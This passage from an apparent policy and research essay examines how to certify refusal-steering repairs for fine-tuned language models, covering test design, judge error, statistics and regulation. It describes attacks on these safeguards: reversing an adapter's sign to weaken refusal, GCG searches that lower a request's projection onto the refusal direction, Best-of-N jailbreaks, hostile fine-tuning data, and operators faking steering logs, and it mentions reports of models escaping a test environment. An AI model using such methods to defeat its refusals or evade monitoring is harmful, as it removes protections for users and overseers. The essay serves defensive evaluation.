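A certificate should state the intervention's formula, layers, strength and vector, and the prompts used to compute the vector. A claim like "Steering keeps this model family safe" is too vague to check. Even a name and a strength are not enough, since two versions of the Safety Direction Adapter with the same formula and strength had opposite effects on Vikhr-Instruct.

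Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse the sign of a published adapter and use it to weaken refusal, so they plan to release theirs in stages after a misuse review. A certifier could instead keep the adapter file private and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The certificate should also give a hash of the aligned base model, because a published description may not identify it reliably. It should define the class of fine-tuning it covers in terms that customisers can check against their own records, such as "LoRA with a rank of at most 16, on English clinical notes, for at most five passes". A phrase like "ordinary business use" would be too vague to settle hard cases.

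For each harm it covers, the certificate should name the test prompts, the judge, the model's standing instruction, the sampling settings and the chat format. Han and Takahashi used one chat format for all their models, and they note that their results therefore don't estimate how each model behaves in its own format.

The pass mark needs a reference point for each measure. Let H be the harmful-response rate, O the over-refusal rate and A the accuracy on the customiser's task. A workable rule for every checkpoint, with illustrative limits in percentage points, is

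H_repaired ≤ H_base + 2

O_repaired ≤ O_unrepaired + 2

A_repaired ≥ A_unrepaired − 1

The test compares the repaired model's safety with that of the aligned base, because the repair is meant to restore the base's safe behaviour. It compares usefulness with the unrepaired model, which the customiser would otherwise have. A ratio such as gap recovery would make a poor pass mark, since it has no meaning for a model that fine-tuning did not damage.

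The certifier must fix these reference points in advance. On the over-refusal measure, where higher is better, Han and Takahashi's small Llama models scored 30.0 without the adapter and 27.9 with it, while the aligned base scored 27.4. A developer who could choose the comparison after testing could report either a loss of 2.1 points against the model without the adapter or a gain of 0.5 against the aligned base.

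Leaving out the limits on usefulness would also exaggerate the repair's benefit. Han and Takahashi's adapter gained an average of 2.3 and 2.8 points on the small Llama and Qwen groups across all four measures. If they had averaged only the safety and cyber scores, the gains would have been 5.7 and 6.3 points.

### Which fine-tuned models to test

The certifier needs models from every class of fine-tuning that the certificate covers. A certificate for all customised versions of a base would need at least these:

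| Class | What to include | Why it needs its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless narrow tasks | Classification, tool calls, one-letter answers | Judges can mistake unusual output for harm |
| Domain data | Clinical, legal and financial text | General benchmarks can miss harms specific to the field |
| Reasoning training | Each model with reasoning on and off | Safety can change with the setting |
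| Preference training | Models trained on ranked answers or by reinforcement learning | The training can reward or punish refusal directly |
| Narrow harmful data | Datasets with a rising share of bad examples | The damage can spread beyond the topic of the data |
| Merged or compressed models | Blends of several models, pruned models, weights stored at lower precision | The repair may not fit or may lose accuracy |
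| Public models of unknown recipe | Models chosen by the certifier | A repair can do much worse on other people's models |

For the classes that the certifier trains itself, it can use SafeTune's procedure, which fine-tunes models with a fixed, logged recipe so another laboratory can reproduce checkpoints with about the same amount of safety drift. The certifier should train several copies with different random seeds and test both early and final checkpoints, since the choice of seed and checkpoint can change the result.

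*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how to build the harmful-data class. The researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, a far larger shift than training on correct advice produced. A certifier can use a series like this to find the share of harmful advice at which a repair stops working.

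Compressed models deserve more attention than researchers have given them. Han and Takahashi counted 230 compressed versions and 25 merges of Llama-3.2-1B on Hugging Face. None of the 20 derivatives they tested is listed as a merge or a lower-precision copy, but one had been pruned, meaning that its maker had removed some of the weights. Some of this model's matrices no longer had the expected shape, so the adapter fitted it only partly. The model's average score fell by 2.8 points with the adapter, though the partial fit may not be the cause.

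Storing the weights at lower precision could undo the edit. In a model with 2,048 activations per token, an edit with λ = 0.2 changes a typical weight by roughly 0.2/√2,048, or 0.4 per cent of its size. Weights stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values before scaling, so the rounding is much coarser than the edit. The edit's overall effect may survive because it is spread over millions of weights, but only a test of the compressed file can show whether it does.

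Applicants should not see the test models or prompts in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to test models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process images and text. A certifier could withhold both checkpoints and prompts in the same way.

The certifier should publish results for the aligned base, the unrepaired model and the repaired model. For each measure, it should report the worst checkpoint's score as well as the mean, because the worst checkpoint for safety may not be the worst for over-refusal.

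### When the judges disagree

Han and Takahashi's three judges all agreed on only 22.4 per cent of 275,966 responses. Most of the labels had two options, such as "refusal" and "accept", and three judges choosing by coin toss would all agree 25 per cent of the time. Hard cases alone would not push agreement below that level. Probably either the judges favoured different labels or some of their replies were malformed.

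The instructions may be partly to blame. For eight of the 15 benchmarks, the judge saw the model's answer without the request, so it could not tell whether an explanation of how an attack works was a lesson for defenders or help for a criminal. Two of the judges were also the aligned base models for families in the test, a conflict of interest that a certifier should avoid.

The choice of judge can reverse the result. The table shows the average change in the safety score with the adapter, in points.

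| Source of the labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen judge alone | +12.1 | −3.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Llama judge alone | −0.1 | +2.0 | −3.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemma judge alone | −0.1 | −22.0 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The single-judge rows leave out two of the small Llama models and one of the small Qwen models, which could explain part of the difference in those columns. The Llama-3.1-8B column isn't affected by these omissions, and using the Llama judge alone still changes its result from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 3.8. Han and Takahashi prefer the majority label for this reason, but they had no human labels, so their results can't show that the majority was right.

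Automated judges do much better when the question is simple. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges decided whether a model had declined to translate or summarise a text. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. They agreed less, at 0.75 to 0.80, on whether the model had added a disclaimer.

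The certificate therefore has to define a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any statement by the model that it can't or won't help as a refusal, even if the model then gives the content. That definition suits a study of refusal language, but a certifier who used it would pass a model that apologised and then explained how to make a poison. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) separates six criteria and measures how consistently judges apply them without reference answers. Consistency is worth checking, but it doesn't show that the judgments are correct.

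Even a good judge can distort a low rate. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven automated methods with human labels on 2,250 responses. The best, GuardReasoner-8B, agreed with the human label 95.1 per cent of the time. It caught 95.9 per cent of refusals and wrongly labelled 5.8 per cent of the other answers as refusals. If a model really refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests, this judge would report

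0.959 × 5 + 0.058 × 95 ≈ 10.3 per cent

A certificate with a limit of 10 per cent would fail the model, although its true rate is half that. The certifier can correct for the error with

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of real refusals that the judge catches and f is the share of other answers that it mislabels. Both must come from human labels on the models under test. If steering changes a model's style so that f rises by 3 points, the judge will report nearly 3 points of extra over-refusal that does not exist. The certifier should therefore measure s and f separately for the base, the unrepaired models and the repaired ones.

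Attacks make judging harder still. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People then labelled the responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 of 6,642 cases. (The paper's percentages appear to be reversed, and it also gives the total as 6,442.) On average, four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance against the human labels.

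That sample leaves out every response that the first judge marked as safe, including many obvious refusals, so the judges would look more accurate if tested on all the responses. But it shows that people should check an attack's alleged successes before a certifier reports them. Those checks correct only for false alarms. People must also read some of the responses marked as safe, because a certificate does more harm when the judge misses real failures than when it raises false alarms.

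### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive test searches for new jailbreaks with the repair installed and lets the attacker exploit how the repair works. Replaying old jailbreaks against a repaired model is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who knows about the repair.

An attacker who has the refusal direction could, for example, adapt GCG to search for a string that lowers the request's projection onto that direction. Proportional steering would be easier to defeat this way than constant steering. In the earlier invented example, the model refuses above 4 and a harmful request has a projection of 3 after fine-tuning. Adding a constant 2 fails only if the attacker lowers the projection to 2. Multiplying the projection by 1.5 fails at about 2.67, because the amount added shrinks as the projection falls. With conditional steering, the attacker could look for wording that doesn't trigger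 the steering.

The certificate has to state what the attacker can see and how many attempts they get. Someone who holds the weights can remove the repair, so no certificate for an open model could honestly cover that person. It could cover people who only send messages to a service, and their number of attempts matters a great deal. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability

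1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers would report the same 63 per cent for a model that never gave a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

### Long conversations, other languages and tools

A single question and answer is the easiest case. In a long conversation, a user can approach a harmful request gradually, and a system that checks only the opening prompt may never turn its steering on. Long conversations are also harder to label. *MUSE* (2026) compared its judge's labels with people's on 140 responses from longer conversations and found a kappa of 0.61 or 0.57, depending on the cutoff between refusal and compliance. Two people who labelled the same 50 responses reached only 0.56 and 0.69.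 With agreement this low, a certifier should not claim that a model passed by one percentage point.

The certificate should list the languages tested, since a steering threshold set in English may be wrong in other languages. Any automated judge should also be checked in each language. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses for comparison with an automated judge. Kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in mixed-language text. Agreement was high throughout but lower outside English. The researchers treat it as stable, but the samples of 55 to 75 responses each are too small to show how much lower it is.

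A model with tools can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by sending a patient's record to the wrong address. The certifier therefore has to test the model's actions as well as its words, in a closed environment with fake records and accounts. PYMNTS links the growing interest in independent testing to reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face. None of the evidence on transferred refusal steering shows that it stops a harmful tool call once the model has accepted a task, so a certificate based on that evidence should exclude tools that can change anything.

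### Proving that the intervention is on

A weight edit is the easier form to verify. An inspector with the fine-tuned file and the certified vector can recompute the edit and compare the result with the file on the server. The inspector should also confirm that every intended matrix changed, since the adapter can install only partly on a pruned model.

With run-time steering, the server can record the projection just before and after the intervention for a random sample of real requests. Under constant addition, the difference should equal α, apart from rounding. Under conditional steering, it should be α when the switch is on and zero otherwise. If the switch stays off for a month, that is a reason to investigate.

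Operators could falsify these records, so the inspector needs an independent check. The inspector could compare next-word probabilities, as described earlier, on prompts where steering makes a clear difference. These prompts must look like ordinary traffic, or an operator could recognise them and steer only those. Some processors can also sign a record of the software they have loaded, a technique called remote attestation. This is good evidence that the certified code is running, but it does not show that the code makes the model safer.

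For a closed service that returns only text, the inspector still needs access to the developer's systems.

### Changes that require a new test

Changing the vector, the strength, the layers or the aligned base should void the certificate, because the certifier never tested that combination. New fine-tuned weights within the covered class should need an acceptance test, as should a new compression method, standing instruction, chat format, reasoning setting or version of the serving software. Adding a persona vector, a tool or another language should suspend the certificate until the certifier has tested the addition.

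Operators may not notice every change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that providers update models under the same name, so a customer of a hosted service may have a different model from the one that passed. Regular monitoring can reveal such a change, but only if the certifier knows how much the results vary by chance. Two runs of an unchanged model can differ because the model and the judge both vary slightly between runs. The certifier should measure that variation first and set the retest threshold above it.

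The certificate should also expire on a fixed date, even if nothing in the product changes, because attackers will find new methods.

### What existing standards supply

NIST has published the most relevant guidance, all of it voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft for developers, deployers and outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. A certifier could use the draft for the prompt tests, but the announcement mentions neither fine-tuned models nor changes to activations, and it acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation goal.

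NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is broader. It introduces a four-stage method for combining several tests into a customised assessment of language models and systems that use tools. The method could include a test of steering, but an organisation has to supply its own requirements. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical uncertainty of benchmark scores, using 22 advanced models as examples.

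NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network for AI evaluation, covers automated tests but excludes adversarial testing of safeguards (including automated refusal tests) and the interpretation of results. It also leaves much of the method for testing tool-using systems to other documents. A certificate for steering would depend heavily on all three.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its responsibilities, risk assessments and records. A company can be certified to it, but the certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any model. It could give an auditor some confidence that the company keeps track of its checkpoints. ISO and IEC also publish technical documents on testing AI systems.

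The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A test of a steered system included in these standards could therefore carry legal weight that NIST's guidance lacks.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a product test. It grades a system's responses to hazardous prompts and keeps some of the prompts hidden. Because it grades responses, it could be used to compare a customised model with and without steering, but a good grade would not show which safeguard was responsible. We have not confirmed whether AILuminate, the ISO/IEC testing documents or the European drafts contain specific provisions for fine-tuned models or internal interventions.

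### The comparison with medical devices

US medical-device law offers a model for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, a maker of software that reads X-rays might retrain it on images from additional scanners.

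A certificate for a base family would similarly define a range of fine-tuning and a test for each resulting model. The comparison fits best when one company controls the base model, the customised versions and the steering, and fits poorly when strangers fine-tune a developer's open weights. The FDA knows who makes the change and can act against that company, whereas the base developer may not know that a customised version exists.

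The comparison also gives only limited support to advance approval, because the manufacturer still has to test each change against the criteria in its plan before releasing it. An equivalent certificate would let a customiser skip a new full certification, but the customiser would still have to run the acceptance test on the new checkpoint.

### A certificate for invented clinical assistants

Suppose a software company makes assistants for hospital staff. It fine-tunes one aligned base model separately for each hospital's departments, runs every model itself, and applies for a certificate. The details and figures below are invented.

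| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aligned base | One 8-billion-weight chat model, identified by its hash |
| Intervention | Proportional weight edit in all 32 layers, λ = 0.2, with the vector file identified by its hash; applied after fine-tuning and before compression to 8 bits |
| Fine-tuning covered | LoRA with a rank of at most 16, at most five passes, anonymised clinical notes in English |
| Use covered | Hospital staff; conversations of up to 30 turns; a search tool that cannot change records |
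| Harms covered | Help with poisoning, theft of controlled drugs and disclosure of patient data |
| Not covered | Medical errors, bias, backdoors, preference training, merged models and deliberate removal of refusal |
| Attackers covered | People who can send messages, with up to 100 attempts per request |
| Judging | Majority of three automated judges, corrected with human labels from every group of models |
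| Proof of operation | Monthly comparison of the served files with the certified edit, plus disguised test prompts |
| New checkpoints | Acceptance test before release |
| End of certificate | After 12 months, or on any change to the base, vector, strength or layers |

The over-refusal test uses real questions from staff. A nurse may need to know what dose of insulin is fatal, so a model that refuses all questions about lethal doses would be dangerous in a hospital.

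The certifier trains its own models within the covered class and gets these results, in per cent:

| Measure | Aligned base | Unrepaired mean | Repaired mean | Worst repaired model | Limit for every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | 4 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Requests on which an adaptive attack succeeds | 20 | 38 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Harmless staff questions refused | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1.8 points above its unrepaired version | 2 points above |
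| Accuracy on clinical tasks | 70 | 78 | 77.6 | 0.9 points below its unrepaired version | 1 point below |

The mean results are within every limit, but the certifier refuses the application because one model gives harmful responses to 9 per cent of requests. The company had supplied notes from a poison-control centre for that model, and fine-tuning on them taught it to answer questions about toxic doses in detail.

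The company could ask to exclude poison-control notes from the covered class. The certifier should then train and test new models within the narrower class. If it only deleted the failed model and approved the rest, the company would be choosing the class after seeing the scores.

If those pass, a hospital can later add a cardiology model by running the acceptance test. It would need a new certificate to let the assistant order drugs as well as search records, because a mistaken order could harm a patient even if every written answer passed.

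## How many fine-tuned models and prompts a certificate needs

In the invented hospital case, the certifier refused the certificate because of one model, which it might have missed if it had trained fewer. The tested models are a sample of the present and future models that a family certificate covers, so the number of models usually matters more than the number of prompts.

### What a clean test says about one model

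Suppose a model gives harmful responses to a fraction p of the requests that a certificate covers. Its chance of getting through n independent requests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's failure rate is p, setting the probability of seeing no failures in n requests to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model gives no harmful response to 300 requests, the certifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, at least 95 in 100 such tests would produce at least one harmful response.

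Most repaired models won't have a perfect record. The repaired hospital models averaged 5 per cent against a limit of 6. With 300 requests, a measured rate of 5 per cent is uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction, so the test can't show that such a model is under the limit. Reducing the uncertainty to 1 point takes about 1,800 requests per model.

### How many models

The same formula works with models in place of prompts. If only 95 per cent of the models in a class would pass, the chance that 59 randomly drawn models all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. A certifier that sees all 59 pass can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of the models in the class would pass. The table shows how many models the certifier needs to test if it allows a few failures.

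| Share of models claimed to pass | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The certifier has to choose the column before testing. Otherwise it could keep adding models after each failure until the numbers worked.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest models, but good repairs often fail it. A repair that works on 99 per cent of models has only a 55 per cent chance of passing a test on 59 models with no failures allowed. It has a 76 per cent chance of passing a test on 93 models with at most one failure allowed.

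Even if 95 per cent of fine-tuned models pass, 42 of the 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on Hugging Face could fail, so each new checkpoint would still need its acceptance test.

### What the published samples support

HyperSafe, the system that fits a classifier to each checkpoint, succeeded on all 12 held-out models in each base family. Twelve passes out of 12 support only the claim that at least 78 per cent of models would pass. Even that claim assumes the passes are independent, but each hypernetwork served four of the models, so one good hypernetwork could account for four passes. If each of the three hypernetworks counts as a single trial, three successes out of three lower the figure to 37 per cent.

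The Safety Direction Adapter, a steering method, made three of eight small Llama derivatives worse on the four-measure average. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such models it would make worse runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. Without the three models that probably never had the aligned base's safety training, the count is two of five, and the interval widens to about 5 to 85 per cent. These samples are too small to show whether the adapter does harm rarely or usually.

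These figures also assume random sampling, but Han and Takahashi hand-picked their models, and Aliev and colleagues chose the 22 datasets themselves. The intervals account for sampling error but not for a biased choice of models, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A certifier could pick 59 models at random from the public derivatives of a base model. That sample would still leave out private models, which probably include most hospital and company models. It would also contain few models of any rare type. Merged models were about 1.5 per cent of the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives that Han and Takahashi counted, so a sample of 59 would include fewer than one on average. Making a separate 95 per cent claim for each of the seven classes of fine-tuning listed earlier would take 413 models, 59 for each class.

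If the certifier trains the models itself, it has to draw the datasets and settings at random from the covered class. Training 59 models on one dataset with different random seeds would show how well the repair works despite random variation in training, but would give little evidence about whether it works on models trained on the next customer's data.

### Why more prompts can't replace more models

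Testing 20 models on 300 prompts each produces 6,000 answers. If none were harmful, the rule of three would seem to put the failure rate below 0.05 per cent. But the rule assumes independent answers, and answers from the same model tend to be good or bad together. With k models and m prompts each, the number of independent prompts that the test is worth is

k·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95, and the 6,000 answers are worth about 376. The bound on the average failure rate is then 0.8 per cent, not 0.05.

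| Models | Prompts per model | Total answers | Worth in independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 376 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 397 |
| 59 | 102 | 6,018 | 995 |
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 2,449 |

Testing ten times as many prompts on the same 20 models adds almost nothing, and no number of prompts could raise the total above 400. Spreading the prompts over more models helps a lot, but 30 prompts are too few to judge any one model. To reach a verdict on every model, a certifier needs many models and many prompts.

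A correlation of 0.05 may be too low. Before repair, the 12 held-out Llama models in the HyperSafe experiment complied with between 8.6 and 41.7 per cent of the same 700 BeaverTails requests. This variation implies a correlation of about 0.1, which means the 8,400 answers provide only as much information as about 120 independent ones.

Answers from one model can also be related, for example when a tester samples several responses to each request. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluation statistics, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for this. If they tripled, 300 answers would give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and a test with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 9 per cent.

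An average can also hide failures within a single model. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned model can meet a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a substantial share of the safety prompts.

### How judge errors change the numbers

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful responses (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones (f = 0.02). The formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then gives a reported failure rate of 0.9 + 1.98, or about 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

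Used by itself, such a judge would make a no-failures test useless, because a perfectly safe model would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of answering 300 requests without being flagged. People can fix this by checking the flagged answers. There would be about 350 across 59 safe models, which is manageable.

Missed failures are harder to deal with because the certifier doesn't know which answers to recheck. If the judge flags nothing in 300 answers, the certifier has to divide the 1 per cent bound by s, the share of failures the judge catches. The bound becomes 1.1 per cent if s is 0.9, and 5 per cent if s is 0.2. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The usual correction for judge error, from the previous section, can't account for such missed defects, because a reported rate of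 zero always produces a corrected rate of zero or less.

The correction is itself uncertain because the certifier must estimate s and f from human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. In the example above, testing the model on 300 prompts leaves a standard error of about 1.1 points in the corrected rate. Estimating f from 200 human-labelled safe answers introduces a similar error, which brings the combined standard error to about 1.6 points. With a corrected rate of 1 per cent, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 4 per cent.

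A worse judge widens the range quickly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows as 1/(s − f)², so halving the gap between s and f quadruples the variance. On average, the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

A certifier can allow for judge error and for the variation between models at the same time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for reviews of scientific papers, and the procedure carries over with models in place of papers:

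1. Draw models at random from the tested set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Pool the judge's labels for them.
2. Draw new values of s and f from the range that the human labels allow.
3. Calculate the corrected failure rate.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. It fails when no model has any flagged answers, because every redraw then gives the same result. In that case the certifier should go back to the exact formula for zero failures.

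### Customers who choose data to defeat the repair

Random sampling can't show that a repair will withstand a customer who is trying to break it. Suppose one dataset in 1,000 within the covered class defeats the repair. A random sample of 59 would miss every such dataset 94 per cent of the time, but a hostile customer can keep searching until they find one.

Random changes to a model's weights can do much less damage to its safety than deliberate ones. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B that moved its weights a distance of about 251, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On average, the model still responded safely to at least 90 per cent of AdvBench requests. A short training run on harmful examples moved the weights by only 0.071, but safety collapsed quickly as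 the weights moved in that direction, while knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

The same team compared the insecure-code dataset behind emergent misalignment with a matching set of secure code. Safety degraded much sooner along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code one, although general knowledge held up equally well along both. A dataset that looks like ordinary programming work can therefore damage safety far more than a typical dataset of the same size.

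A certifier can look for such cases with a worst-case search. Searching over the weights directly is too harsh to be useful. When Chen and colleagues did this, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, in all three models they tested. A better search stays within the terms of the certificate. For the hospital assistants, a hired team would use only the permitted training settings and look for the clinical notes that do the most damage after repair. It would probably have tried notes on poisoning early. For broader attacks, the certifier could use *TamperBench* (2026), a suite for stress-testing safety under fine-tuning and tampering.

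One failure shows that the covered class is too wide. If the team finds none, it can state in the certificate how many training runs it tried and what it knew about the repair. It can't turn that into a percentage, because the runs aren't a random sample and a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Could a proof replace the sample?

In principle, a proof could cover every weight change up to a stated size, whatever data caused it. The proof would need to establish how fast safety can fall as the weights change.

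Latif and colleagues' method for restoring safety to reasoning models pulls the weights back towards their starting point during training, which limits how far they can move. Using that limit to bound the change in the unsafe rate requires a further constant, which nobody has estimated. The researchers say their result is not a safety certificate and does not guarantee that a refusal direction survives.

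Randomised smoothing supplies the missing constant by changing the model. The operator adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and serves the noisy model. Two models that are close together become nearly indistinguishable once both are blurred by enough noise, so their average safety scores can't differ by much. Researchers first used the technique to protect image classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Chen and colleagues apply it to a language model's weights and obtain

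S_after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_before) − d/σ)

Here S is the noisy model's average score, from 0 to 1, on a safety test; d is the distance fine-tuning moves the weights; and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The formula holds for any training data, including data chosen by a hostile customer.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used σ = 0.003 and a starting score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. Their appendix gives σ as 0.03 in one place, but the distances they report fit 0.003. The table combines the formula with distances they measured.

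| Change to the weights | Distance | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change that still guarantees 0.8 | 0.0013 | 0.8 |
| Edge of the paper's "guaranteed region" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Short training run on harmful examples | 0.071 | 0 |
| Alpaca fine-tune, low learning rate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alpaca fine-tune, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0 |
| Qwen's own further-trained version | 152 | 0 |

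The two Alpaca fine-tunes move the weights 25 and 314 times as far as the guaranteed region extends, and even at the region's edge the formula guarantees almost nothing. A distance of 0.01 spread evenly over 7 billion weights is a change of about one ten-millionth per weight. A guarantee of zero leaves open whether the fine-tuned model is safe.

Chen and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning is safe in practice if it stays within the much larger distance that random noise can cover, about 251. Their measurements give a reason for caution, because the version of Qwen2.5-7B released before instruction training is only 26 away from the instruct model but never had its safety training.

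More noise would extend the guarantee, but too much stops the model from working. Guaranteeing a score of 0.8 after the smaller Alpaca fine-tune would require a σ of about 0.57, whereas the model's coding score fell from 0.88 to zero when the noise reached 0.006. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that safety training can also be fragile under noise in the weights or activations. Chen's team trained a small model of 127 million weights to tolerate more noise, and it forgot less during later fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that this could close the nearly 200-fold gap in a large model.

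The smoothing formula would also hold for a steered model, since it requires only a score between 0 and 1. Steering could raise the starting score, but even if a steered model gave no unsafe response in 100,000 noisy trials, the distance that guarantees a score of 0.8 would grow only to about 0.009. Covering the smaller Alpaca fine-tune would take a distance about 27 times as long.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters copies of a prompt to disrupt attacks like GCG. Under its certificate, changing at least k characters of the attack string stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε. The certificate covers changes to the prompt, not to the weights. It relies on attack success rates measured on a particular model, so a fine-tuned version would need new measurements.

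The closest formal work on steering is *BarrierSteer* (2026), which borrows a method from control engineering. A trained classifier marks out a safe region of activation space, and BarrierSteer corrects the activations during generation to keep them inside it. The correction is only as reliable as the classifier's boundary. Fine-tuning could change what the activations represent, so that a harmful answer falls inside the region marked as safe. We found no published guarantee that covers steering across fine-tuned versions of a model, although our search was limited.

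## Whether steering should be required

Regulators rarely wait for a mathematical guarantee, and they could make rules for customised models based on tests. They first have to decide what a rule would require. It could require steering specifically, set a limit on harmful responses, or specify how deployers must test and repair their models. The case for steering is much stronger under some of these rules than under others.

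### Technique, outcome and process rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in.

- A technique rule, which they call technology-based, applies to what the firm does and names a method or a piece of equipment. For customised models it might read: "Install the base developer's safety vector before release."
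- An outcome rule, or performance-based rule, applies to the result: "The model may comply with at most 2 percentage points more harmful requests than its aligned base."
- A process rule, or management-based rule, applies to planning and internal procedures: "Test every model after fine-tuning, repair or withhold any that fails, and keep the results."

A technique rule suits firms that work in similar ways and whose technology changes little, because one method will fit nearly all of them. An outcome rule suits results that the government can measure accurately at a reasonable cost. In those cases, Coglianese and Lazer expect it to cost less than a technique rule, since each firm can choose the cheapest method that works. They see the strongest case for a process rule where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

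People who fine-tune models range from individuals to multinational companies, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The paper reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Steering technology is also still changing, as most of the methods described here date from 2024 or later.

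How well a certifier can measure outcomes depends on the product. With enough prompts and human labels, a certifier can find out how often a clinical assistant helps with poisoning, but no test gives a single reliable figure for the safety of a general chatbot. In theory, then, a process rule fits fine-tuners as a group, and an outcome rule fits narrow products. A technique rule fits only groups of similar models, such as the thousands a hosting company might run on the same base model.

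### The case for naming steering

Steering takes little compute and works on a finished model, so a rule requiring it could apply even to a start-up that has only downloaded someone else's checkpoint. The rule is also easy to enforce when the steering is a weight edit, because an inspector can compare files without choosing a benchmark or settling a dispute between judges.

Steering is also quick to update. A provider that meets a new jailbreak could retrain the model, but Stickland and colleagues point out that retraining may change the model's behaviour in every customer's workflow. With steering, the provider can intervene only on suspicious requests, and can use a different vector for each request in a batch. There are other quick fixes, though. The same researchers tested a stricter standing instruction and a very small LoRA adapter, and the smallest adapter takes almost as little compute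 to run as a vector.

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) suggests steering as an extra safety layer just before deployment, particularly for people with little computing power. He steered a small Google model towards duty-based or consequence-based moral reasoning. In the example he gives, steering changed the model's reasons but not its decision. The suggestion is sensible, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether steering would stop a harmful answer.

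The best argument for requiring steering is that some deployers would otherwise use no safeguard at all. Across the 20 public models that Han and Takahashi tested, the adapter raised the safety score by about 5.5 points on average and the four-measure average by about 1.5. A regulator interested in total harm might accept that seven of the 20 came out worse overall. However, those averages come from hand-picked models and depend heavily on the judge, so they are a weak basis for a rule covering every model.

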